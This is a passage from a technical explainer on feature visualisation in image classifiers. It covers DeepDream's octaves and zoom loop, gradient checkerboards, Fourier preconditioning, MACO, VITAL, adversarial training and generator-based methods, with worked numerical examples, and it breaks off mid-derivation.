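The photograph also influences which patterns form. In the Google team's examples, rocks and trees turned into buildings. The network's training data matter too. According to the notebook, many of the pictures in Google's original post came from a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. GoogLeNet's training set includes many animals, so the same photograph would probably give quite different results in the two networks.

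Starting from noise removes the influence of the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues did this with the Places network and described the pictures as "purely the result of the neural network". The noise can be faint, as in the 2016 notebook, which starts from an almost uniform grey with colour values between 100 and 101. Such a picture leaves many channels inactive, so when the notebook visualises a single channel, it uses the layer's values from before negative sums are replaced with zero. This way, even a channel with a negative sum has a gradient.

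### The zoom loop

In the notebook's zoom loop, each of a hundred runs starts from the previous picture enlarged by 5%, and the program saves every result as a frame. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* explains that without a change between runs, feedback would only repeat or strengthen the features of the first picture. The zoom enlarges each pattern beyond the size at which the filters respond to it, and new patterns can form inside it. At 5% per run, a pattern takes about seven runs to grow by a factor of 1.4, the ratio between adjacent octaves. *Neural synthesis* starts its loop from noise and crops 10 pixels from each edge of a 200-pixel square, which enlarges the picture by 11% per run. It suggests sliding, rotating or distorting the picture instead.

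The zoom alone removes much of the original photograph's influence. After 14 enlargements, the frame covers less than half the width of the original. The frame that the notebook displays comes after 29 enlargements and covers 23% of the width, or about 230 pixels. The last of the hundred frames covers a patch about six pixels wide and comes after 4,000 steps of gradient ascent, so almost everything in it must come from the network.

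### Later versions and tiled gradients

Google's archived code needs Caffe, an older programming library. The TensorFlow tutorial is a maintained alternative, and the output printed with it dates from December 2025. Its settings differ from those of the 2015 notebook in almost every respect, as do those of the Keras version:

| Setting | 2015 notebook | Keras version | TensorFlow tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
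| Network | GoogLeNet | InceptionV3 | InceptionV3 |
| Layers | 4c | mixed4 to mixed7 | mixed3 and mixed5 |
| Objective | Half the sum of squares | Weighted mean squares | Sum of the layer means |
| Sizes | 4, ratio 1.4 | 3, ratio 1.4 | 5, ratio 1.3 |
| Longer side in the example (pixels) | 373 to 1,024 | 489 to 960 | 295 to 845 |
| Steps per size | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Divisor for the gradient | Mean absolute value | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
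| Step size in colour levels | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Random shift (pixels) | Up to 32 | None | Up to 512 |

The tutorial begins with a run of 100 steps at one size, without random shifts. It lists three faults in the result: noise, low resolution, and patterns that all have the same granularity. It then adds octaves, using five sizes that range from smaller than the photograph, which is 500 pixels on its longer side, to larger. The program shrinks the final picture back to that size. The full version takes 500 steps, compared with 40 in the 2015 notebook, so the picture can move much further from the photograph.

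The tutorial also enlarges the whole picture between octaves, including the photograph. Any fine detail that the photograph lost when the program first shrank it to 295 pixels never comes back. The Keras version restores the loss by comparing the photograph at the new size, p, with an enlarged copy of the smaller photograph, U(b). The difference p − U(b) is exactly the detail that shrinking removed. Adding it to the enlarged picture U(b + d) gives

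U(b + d) + p − U(b) = p + U(d)

This gives the same starting picture as Google's 2015 code, because interpolation treats b and d separately. Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook uses this form and adds the difference before the steps at the new size. fchollet adds it after those steps, so the network works on a slightly blurred photograph.

A picture the size of a poster would soon fill a graphics card's memory, because back-propagation has to store the activations of all the layers it passes through. Both the 2016 notebook and the tutorial therefore cut the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, calculate the gradient for each tile separately, and put the results together.

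A neuron near the edge of a tile gets no input from pixels on the other side, so patterns would break off there, leaving visible seams. The random shift also solves this by moving the picture by up to a full tile before each step, so that the edges fall in a different place each time.

The tutorial's code skips the last tile in each row and column unless it is the only one. At the largest size, 845 pixels on the longer side, a step therefore changes only a 512-pixel stretch along that side. The random shifts change which part the code skips, so 100 steps cover the whole picture. The 2016 notebook skips a leftover strip only if it is no wider than half a tile.

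### Laplacian-pyramid normalisation

Octaves did not remove all the fine-grained noise. The 2016 notebook, which visualises single channels from a grey starting picture, describes the multi-scale results as still mostly high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Blurring the picture slightly at every step would give coarser patterns a chance to develop, but would take more steps. Mordvintsev instead strengthened the coarse part of the gradient directly.

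The method uses a Laplacian pyramid, a way of splitting an image into bands from fine to coarse. The program blurs the gradient, keeps every second pixel in each direction, and enlarges the result to the original size. Subtracting this from the gradient leaves the finest band. The program then splits the shrunken version in the same way, four times in all, which gives four bands and a small coarse remainder. It divides each of the five by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and adds them up again:

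ĝ = Σ Uᵏ(hₖ / rms(hₖ)), summed over k = 0 to 4

Here hₖ is the k-th band, starting with the finest, and Uᵏ enlarges it k times, back to full size.

A row of four pixels shows the effect, with averages over pairs of pixels in place of the blur. If the gradient is (11, −9, 9, −11), the pair averages are 1 and −1, so the coarse part is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the fine part is (10, −10, 10, −10). Dividing the whole gradient by its average size of 10 gives (1.1, −0.9, 0.9, −1.1), which is almost pure alternation. Dividing each part by its own root mean square instead gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which add up to (2, 0, 0, −2). The picture now gets brighter on the left and darker on the right, a change that the alternation had obscured.

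With this method, the notebook produced smooth images in ten steps per octave, which took a few seconds on a graphics card. *Feature Visualization* explains the method as a change in how fast the program moves in each direction. The objective's maxima stay the same, but the program may reach a different one. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently points toward them.

*Neural synthesis* describes the program as splitting the image into bands, but its code, taken from Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook, splits the gradient. The notebook does not split the gradient this way for DeepDream, and its section on photographs goes back to dividing the whole gradient by its mean absolute value.

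### Optimising all sizes at once

DeepDream finishes one size before it starts the next. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, treat the picture as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and change all of them at every step. The formula is

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ U(Pᵣ)), summed over the resolutions r

where Pᵣ is the component at resolution r, U enlarges it to full size, and tanh is a smooth function that keeps the colours within the valid range, so the program does not need to clip them.

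This arrangement favours coarse patterns because each value in a coarse component controls many pixels. In an 8 × 8 component, one value controls a block of roughly 28 × 28 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of those pixels' gradients. That sum is 784 if all 784 pixels have a gradient of 1, but zero if the gradients alternate between 1 and −1.

Fort and Whitaker kept the random shifts, of up to 56 pixels, and added noise to the pixels. At every step they averaged over 32 altered copies of the picture. Their target was the final output of CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions, so their results are little evidence about inner layers. They report that neither the components nor the shifts and noise are enough alone. In their published comparison, the picture from plain pixel optimisation looks like noise, the one made with the shifts, noise and several CLIP models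 has some structure, and the one from the full method is coherent. This supports their claim about the shifts and noise but not the one about the components, because no picture shows the components without the shifts and noise.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) applies the method to inner layers. It builds a change to a base image from components of 8 × 8 and larger, again with random shifts and noise. It uses these constraints because unconstrained optimisation produces images that depend on quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

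## Why plain gradient ascent gives noise, and what removes it

Without octaves, random shifts or a normalised gradient, gradient ascent on a single channel usually produces an image that looks like static but strongly activates the channel. *Feature Visualization* calls such an image an optical illusion for neural networks. After many steps, some of what the channel responds to in photographs appears, but fine-grained patterns still dominate, even with a carefully chosen step size.

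Plain gradient ascent produces patterns made up mostly of high frequencies, whereas photographs consist mostly of broad areas that change gradually. The high frequencies come partly from how the network's layers pass the gradient back to the pixels, and partly from what the network has learned to respond to.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

A filter that moves two pixels at a time uses some pixels more than others. For example, if the filter is three pixels wide and its weights are all 1, the first neuron in a row covers pixels 1 to 3, the second 3 to 5 and the third 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 feed two neurons each, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 feed only one. If every neuron counts equally in the objective, the gradient at pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, even though nothing in the picture distinguishes these pixels. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient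 of others.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces checkerboard patterns to this uneven overlap, which arises whenever a filter's width is not a multiple of its stride. GoogLeNet's first layer, with width seven and stride two, has a milder form of it, where each pixel feeds three or four neurons along each axis and between 9 and 16 in total. Several such layers in a row can produce checkerboards at several scales. Checkerboards can also appear when the overlap is even, because the learned weights can still favour some positions, as Odena and colleagues saw in networks that generate images.

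Max-pooling, which GoogLeNet uses between layers, seems to add a less regular pattern. If a neighbourhood contains 3, 5, 4 and 1, only the 5 affects the output, so it gets the whole gradient and the other three get none. Average pooling would give each of the four values a quarter.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested this on ResNet50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip layers. They measured the share of the gradient in high frequencies at each layer and found a jump at every max-pooling step. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the curve clearly diverged from the original. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend to the trained one, so the architecture alone can put high frequencies into the gradient. They studied attribution, which uses the gradient only once, whereas feature visualisation uses it at every step, so the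 patterns can build up.

They also found that a gradient without its high frequencies predicted the effect of a small change to the picture almost as well as the full gradient. Most of the useful information is therefore in the low frequencies. But each step of gradient ascent follows the full gradient, so it adds the high frequencies to the picture too.

### Fine patterns and adversarial examples

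Uneven gradients explain why fine patterns enter the picture. These patterns excite a unit so strongly partly because the picture has so many pixels. Suppose small changes to the 150,528 colour values change a unit's response by a weighted sum of those changes, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each value with a positive weight by one level out of 255, and lowering each value with a negative weight by one level, raises the response by 1,505. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift the response by about 4. A viewer would hardly notice either set of changes. Gradient ascent produces the first set because the gradient gives the sign of every weight.

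Adversarial examples depend on the same sensitivity. These are pictures altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a classifier mislabels them. Both *Feature Visualization* and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describe the noise as closely related to adversarial examples. Attackers and feature visualisation both follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, but an attacker keeps the change small and aims for a wrong label, while feature visualisation lets the change grow to increase a unit's response.

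The connection also holds for whole hidden layers. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* calculates generalised singular vectors for hidden layers, which look like noisy textures. Adding a single texture to photographs made several well-known classifiers mislabel a large share of the photographs, and textures calculated from one network also misled others. The most effective textures tended to come from layers near the input. Some of the textures closely resembled feature visualisations of GoogLeNet's first layer, which detects edges.

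This is relevant to DeepDream because its squared layer objective also favours directions with large singular values. The calculations differ because the 2017 paper limits the change to each pixel and uses a higher power than the square. Even so, a strong response from an entire layer does not prove that a picture contains anything a person would recognise.

### Total variation and blurring

One remedy is to subtract a penalty R for unnatural pictures and maximise J(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A general form is

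R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

where i and j are the row and column of a pixel. With β = 1 this is total variation in the usual sense, and with β = 2 it is the sum of squared differences. Three single rows of pixels show what each version does:

| Row of pixels | Penalty, β = 1 | Penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: ten jumps of 10 levels, up and down in turn | 100 | 1,000 |
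| Sharp edge: one jump of 100 levels | 100 | 10,000 |
| Soft edge: ten jumps of 10 levels, all upward | 100 | 1,000 |

The usual version penalises a sharp edge as much as the noise. The squared version penalises the edge ten times as much as the noise, and favours a blurred edge over a sharp one. Removing noise with either version also discourages the outlines of real objects.

Blurring the picture after every step has a similar effect. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies each wave by

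m(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. If the gradient strengthens a wave by the same amount at every step, the wave stops growing once the blur removes as much as the step adds. Its strength then equals m / (1 − m) steps' worth of growth. With σ = 0.5, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels can reach 81 steps' worth, but one that alternates from pixel to pixel reaches only 0.4. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring is equivalent to a penalty on the squared strength of each wave, with a weight that depends on its frequency.

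Sharp edges also need high frequencies, so the blur softens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, but *Feature Visualization* describes this as only a slight improvement.

The same article places all such constraints on a scale from weak to strong. Optimising without any produces an adversarial example. The strongest constraint allows only photographs from the dataset, which look natural but may contain things that merely occur alongside the feature. Using an image generator trained on photographs is almost as strong a constraint.

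### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Instead of penalising fine patterns, a program can transform the picture randomly before each step. The objective then becomes the average response

J̄(x) = average of J(τ(x)) over random transformations τ

so a picture scores well only if it still excites the unit after small shifts, rotations and changes of size. DeepDream uses only shifts.

Small shifts, rotations and changes of scale disrupt fine patterns most. If a pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, a shift by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a filter that matched it now responds in the opposite direction. A wave that repeats every 20 pixels still matches 95% as well after the same shift. Rotation and scaling have a similar effect, which grows towards the edges. In a picture 224 pixels wide, enlarging by 5% moves the border outwards by about 6 pixels, and rotating by 5 degrees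 moves points on the border by about 10. Such changes leave a dog's eye recognisable but move a fine pattern out of line with the filters.

*Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with another way of limiting high frequencies. However, the transformations also disrupt very fine textures, so units that respond to those textures are harder to visualise.

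### Ascent on waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* also changes what the program adjusts. Instead of pixel values, it adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the picture:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z contains the adjustable numbers, w contains a fixed weight for each frequency, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds up the waves. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so with w = 1/f, typical values of z are about equally large at all frequencies.

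By the chain rule, the gradient for each entry of z is the corresponding wave's weight w times the gradient for the wave itself. Computing the picture from z then multiplies the change in z by w again, so a step of plain gradient ascent changes each wave by η × w² times its gradient. If their gradients are equal, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels changes 100 times as much per step as one that repeats every two.

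Optimising z instead of the picture x is a form of preconditioning. Like Laplacian-pyramid normalisation, it changes the speed of ascent but not the location of the optima. Each x corresponds to exactly one z, because no weight is zero and the Fourier transform is invertible. A picture x and its corresponding z have the same score, so a maximum in one form is also a maximum in the other.

Suppose a picture consists of one coarse wave of strength c and one fine wave of strength h, and the objective is

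J = −½(c − 3)² − ½(h − 3)²

The only maximum is at c = 3 and h = 3. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient ascent brings both waves to 2.6 after 20 steps. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the coarse wave still reaches 2.6 in 20 steps, but the fine wave reaches only 0.06 and would need about 2,100 steps to get to 2.6. If the program stops early, the fine wave hardly shows, even though the best picture still contains it.

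For deep networks, which have many local maxima, *Feature Visualization* could not determine whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also steers it towards smoother maxima. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that preconditioning speeds up the ascent. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce high frequencies even when all other regularisers were turned off.

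The Fourier form needs the weights to suppress high frequencies. Without them, the transform only describes the same picture in other coordinates, and each step of plain gradient ascent changes the picture just as a step on the pixels would, apart from an overall factor. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* presents the Fourier form as suppressing high frequencies by itself, but its printed algorithm has no weights. The paper shows structured images for inner channels of convolutional networks and of a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another. The structure in these images probably comes more from the random transformations that the algorithm also includes.

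Colours need a similar correction, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measured their covariance matrix Σ in the training photographs, factored it as LLᵀ, and wrote each colour as L times three uncorrelated numbers. Ascent on those numbers changes the colour in proportion to Σg instead of the gradient g. For two channels with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient that brightens both, (1, 1), becomes (1.9, 1.9), while one that raises the first and lowers the second, (1, −1), shrinks to (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between the channels, which reduces garish, rainbow-like noise.

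### The 2017 recipe

For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* combined the weighted waves, the uncorrelated colours and random transformations. The program took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that divides each value's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it transformed the picture in this order:

1. Pad the picture by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
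2. Shift it randomly by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Adam also weakens the effect of the weights by evening out the sizes of the gradients. All entries of z then move at similar speeds, so each wave changes roughly in proportion to w instead of w². In the example above, the coarse wave would change about ten times as fast as the fine one, instead of a hundred times.

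The article reports that the images looked much better and developed faster than those from ordinary gradient ascent. This is a judgement by eye, and the article notes that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs different settings.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes

The recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used this Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). On average, these images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs, which was not the case for images from older networks such as VGG. Fel and colleagues suspect that the weights of very deep networks no longer suppress high frequencies.

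Their method, MACO, prevents this with a fixed limit. Every wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and adjusts only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

A program can still move the waves so that their peaks line up into an edge or an eye, but it cannot strengthen any of them. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Unlike preconditioning, MACO changes the optima, because it excludes every picture with other magnitudes. It needs only 256 steps and two random transformations, which are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the picture on average.

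Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on three networks, two of them vision transformers, using three scores. The first measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. The second, FID, compares the whole collection of images with photographs. The third is the share of images that six other classifiers label correctly.

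| Network | Distance: MACO, Fourier, pixels | FID: MACO, Fourier, pixels | Correct labels: MACO, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473, 1,815, 1,866 | 231, 250, 247 | 64–96%, 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097, 1,817, 1,920 | 242, 258, 269 | 48–84%, 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248, 1,837, 1,933 | 313, 318, 346 | 82–97%, 20–64% |

Lower is better for the first two scores, and MACO has the best result on all three. In another experiment, 174 people had to predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite an output neuron more. People who saw MACO images for the neuron did significantly better than those who saw Fourier images. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who saw no images.

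A further test on FlexiViT, in which the researchers removed parts of each method, makes it less clear that the fixed magnitudes deserve the credit:

| Method on FlexiViT | Distance | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO, phases only | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

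When neither method uses transformations, MACO has a slightly better distance and a slightly worse FID. MACO improves greatly only when it also uses noise and crops. The last column shows that both methods reach more than twice as high a logit without the transformations, so the more natural pictures are far from maximising the logit.

These scores apply only to class objectives. For inner layers, Fel and colleagues show example images from four blocks of FlexiViT but no measurements. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* later used MACO on the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then ran the resulting image through the classifier. The top label matched the original prediction in 92% of cases for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. With features from a sparse autoencoder in place of the transformer's neurons, the figure rose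 to 99%. MACO can evidently produce effective images for a transformer, so the low score seems to have come from using neurons as the units.

Fixing the magnitudes can also be too restrictive. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and keeps its magnitudes while strengthening a feature of GoogLeNet. MACO's results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier method's, probably because the constraint was too tight. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that revealing some features, including spurious ones that a network has learned, may require departing from natural magnitudes.

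### VITAL: matching activations on photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference pictures, instead of maximising an activation. For an inner neuron, the references are small patches from different photographs, chosen because they activate the neuron most.

For each channel in several layers below the target, the program sorts the activations by size and compares them with the sorted activations of the references:

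loss = (1/n) Σ (aₖ − rₖ)², summed over k = 1 to n

Here aₖ is the k-th smallest activation in the optimised image, and rₖ is the average of the k-th smallest activations in the references. For example, suppose a channel has activations of 0, 9, 8 and 7 at four positions because the same pattern appears three times, while the references average 0, 0, 1 and 8. In sorted order, the differences are 0, 7, 7 and 1, so the loss is 99/4, or 24.75. Reducing the loss nearly erases two of the three copies. Activation maximisation would strengthen all three, which is why its images often repeat the same pattern.

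An active channel may not contribute to the target neuron. Grass often appears behind birds, for instance, but a neuron that detects beaks may not use it. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. VITAL also uses random shifts and light penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

Görgün and colleagues compared visualisations of 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. The VITAL image excited the neuron more than the photograph did in about 56% of comparisons, against 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. The last two results are surprising because both methods are designed to maximise activation. The settings may be partly responsible. Both methods optimised enlarged crops of the picture, so their patterns could be too small for the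 filters when the network receives the whole picture.

The results for classes differ even more, and there is a similar reason to doubt the baselines. ResNet50 correctly labelled 99.9% of the VITAL images generated from it, 29% of the MACO images and 21% of the Fourier images. Yet when Fel and colleagues tested MACO images from a related ResNet, six other networks labelled 82 to 97% of them correctly. The scores evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up each method.

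A study with 42 people used the same design as the MACO experiment and covered only nine inner neurons. Participants predicted the behaviour of these neurons correctly in 95% of cases with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier images. In a larger study, 58 people rated, among other things, how well images for inner neurons matched reference photographs. VITAL received many more high scores than MACO, but the task favours a method that copies statistics from such photographs.

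This reliance on photographs is VITAL's main weakness as evidence about a unit. In the standard version for classes, which leaves out relevance, the class neuron does not appear in the loss and is represented only by the choice of photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 pictures from outside the class to the references, the share of images that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%. VITAL is therefore close to the dataset end of the scale in *Feature Visualization*, and is unlikely to reveal a preference that the reference photographs do not show.

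Sorting also discards the positions of the activations, which may help explain why VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements such as an ambulance, although the other methods do too. Görgün and colleagues also report that people were less confident about VITAL's images for inner neurons, and that for one vision transformer, its images of some classes, including scorpions, were not recognisable.

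### Networks trained to resist small changes

All of these remedies alter the search for a picture and leave the network as it is. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, changed the network instead. They used adversarial training, which looks for the most harmful small change to each training picture and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right answer:

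minimise over θ: average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error on picture x with label y, δ for the change and ε for its maximum size.

They trained ResNet-50 networks this way and ran gradient ascent on single units in the last layer before the class scores, without penalties, transformations or Fourier weights. The images showed recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same feature whether ascent started from a photograph or noise. The features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Images from ordinary ResNet-50 networks looked meaningless and often hardly differed from the starting picture. Even with random shifts and rotations, images from an ordinary VGG16 were much harder to interpret.

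The adversarially trained and ordinary networks have the same architecture, including strides and pooling, so uneven gradients cannot be the whole cause of the noise. The result is consistent with Muzellec and colleagues' finding for an untrained network if the architecture puts high frequencies into the gradient and training determines how strongly the units respond to them. Ordinary training lets a network rely on faint patterns that help it classify photographs, even if people cannot see them, whereas adversarial training penalises that reliance.

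Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that, for certain choices of loss, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising how much the network can amplify a small change to a training picture. In their experiments, adversarial changes tended to align with the top singular vectors of the network's Jacobian, and adversarial training reduced the singular values. Under the squared layer objective, growth along a singular vector is a factor of 1 + ησ² per step, so reducing σ from 10 to 3 with η = 0.01 would cut the growth per step from 100% to 9%. Roth and colleagues analysed the network's final outputs, so applying their result to inner layers is an extrapolation.

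Fel and colleagues also treat high-frequency patterns as a sign that a network lacks robustness, and note that the patterns are less common in adversarially trained networks.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the images by eye and worked only with the layer just before the output, so their result is only weak evidence about middle layers such as 4c. Adversarial training also cannot be used to inspect an existing network, because it changes the network's features and usually lowers its accuracy. The clearer images show the features of the new network. The ordinary network may rely on patterns that people cannot interpret, and if so, a method that removes those patterns from the image also hides part of what the network's units respond to.

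## Using image generators to keep the result natural

Penalties, random shifts and frequency weights suppress noise without using any information about what objects look like. An image generator is a network trained to produce realistic pictures, so it can use what it has learned about their appearance to restrict the search to pictures that resemble photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes the results of this method as the most photorealistic of any approach, but cautions that it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from the network under study and which came from the generator.

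### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a picture. The set of all possible codes is the generator's latent space. Their program leaves the pixels alone and changes the code y to maximise

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the generated picture, a is the activation of the chosen neuron, and λ = 0.005 sets a small penalty on large codes. Back-propagation runs from the neuron to the pixels as usual, then carries on through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

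The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. It was trained to produce pictures that matched the original photograph in pixels and in features, and that another network could not tell from real photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues tried generators trained on CaffeNet's earlier layers, the pictures were full of repeated fragments. They suspect this happened because each activation in an earlier layer controls only a small region, so nothing coordinates the whole picture.

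The effect of this restriction is visible with a very small generator that turns one number z into two equally bright pixels, x₁ = x₂ = z. The neuron from the first section has activation max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂). Ascent on the pixels brightens the first and darkens the second, but ascent on z brightens both, because the activation becomes 3z − 2z = z. If both pixels start at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, one step on z raises the activation to 0.6, compared with 1.8 for one step on the pixels. The generated picture is free of noise because neighbouring pixels have no contrast, but this also hides the neuron's response to that contrast.

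### How much comes from the generator

To test how much the generator determines the result, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. They altered the photographs for the first network by cutting them into quarters and reassembling them in random order, for the second by swapping the colour channels, and for the third by blurring. They then visualised the class neurons with the same generator, which had been trained on ordinary photographs. The images for neurons trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, while those for neurons trained on ordinary photographs often showed coherent, natural-looking objects.

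The generator therefore doesn't force normal colours and layouts onto every picture. But these alterations were drastic, so the test provides little evidence about finer details. If a hidden neuron responds to fur, the generator might add an eye because fur and eyes often appear together in photographs.

For hidden neurons in CaffeNet, the pictures often agreed with those from an earlier method with hand-designed constraints, and had more realistic colours and textures. Faces of people and animals came out badly, so a poor picture of a face-detecting neuron may be due to the generator's weakness. Picture quality also dropped for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose architectures differ from CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by picking the best-looking results. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, so a recognisable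 picture is not necessarily a better account of the neuron.

Different generators can also produce images of different things for the same neuron. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) replaced the code with a text prompt for a text-to-image model. Part of the prompt consists of "soft" tokens, which are lists of numbers used in place of words that need not match any real word. Gradient ascent adjusts these tokens, with new random noise at each step so that the prompt works for many images instead of one. For CaffeNet's "bee" neuron, the 2016 generator produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers without bees.

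Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on flowers, and that the older generator can conceal such a bias because it can only produce the kinds of pictures it was trained on. The flowers could also come partly from associations in the text-to-image model. Testing the classifier on photographs of flowers with and without bees would help settle this.

### From one picture to many

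The 2016 method also tends to produce the same picture again and again. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, found that different random starts often led to nearly the same composition, such as a close-up of a single flower on a green background. They proposed to treat activation maximisation as sampling, meaning drawing pictures at random with suitable probabilities. For a class y, each step is

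x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term makes the picture more natural, the ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence, and the noise adds variety. Ordinary gradient ascent uses only the ε₂ term. For an inner neuron, the ε₂ term raises the neuron's activation instead.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this to a generator's codes and learned the ε₁ term from data. They tested it on a neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector, in the fifth layer of AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet. The pictures included human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house. Their preferred noise setting was only 10⁻¹⁷, so most of the variety probably came from the learned term.

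In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues make the whole distribution of pictures the target. They first describe what ordinary regularised ascent does in these terms. If s(x) is the activation and R(x) the penalty, maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the mode, or most probable picture, of the distribution

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x))

The penalty acts as an image prior proportional to exp(−λR). If the penalty is total variation, for example, the most "natural" images are those of a single colour.

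Their alternative starts from the distribution p of natural images. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a mean activation of at least m. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over pictures x drawn from q

To solve the problem, one minimises KL(q‖p) minus β times the mean activation. At the minimum, log(q(x)/p(x)) equals βs(x) plus a constant, which gives

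q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a tilted distribution: it multiplies the probability of each picture by a factor that grows with its activation. A higher target m requires a larger β.

Suppose there are only three kinds of picture, and β = 1:

| Picture | Activation s | Share in p | p × exp(s) | Share in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 29.5% |
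| Empty tennis court | 2 | 9% | 0.67 | 21.8% |
| Court with a ball | 5 | 1% | 1.48 | 48.7% |

The mean activation rises from 0.23 to 2.87, and the divergence from p is 1.76. A mixture of only skies and balls with the same mean has a divergence of 2.01, so it is further from natural images. Activation maximisation would return only the court with the ball, so it would not show that an empty court also activates the feature.

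Zhou and colleagues show a real feature that behaves much like this. Their samples with lower activation contain green court-like surfaces and line markings, while those with the highest activation all contain a tennis ball. They chose this single example as an illustration, so it doesn't establish how common such features are.

### Why the most probable picture can be untypical

Even when the distribution is right, its mode can look very different from the pictures one would normally draw from it. Let a picture consist of 10,000 numbers, let p be a standard normal distribution for each number independently, and let the activation be the first number, s(x) = x₁. With β = 3, the tilted distribution is

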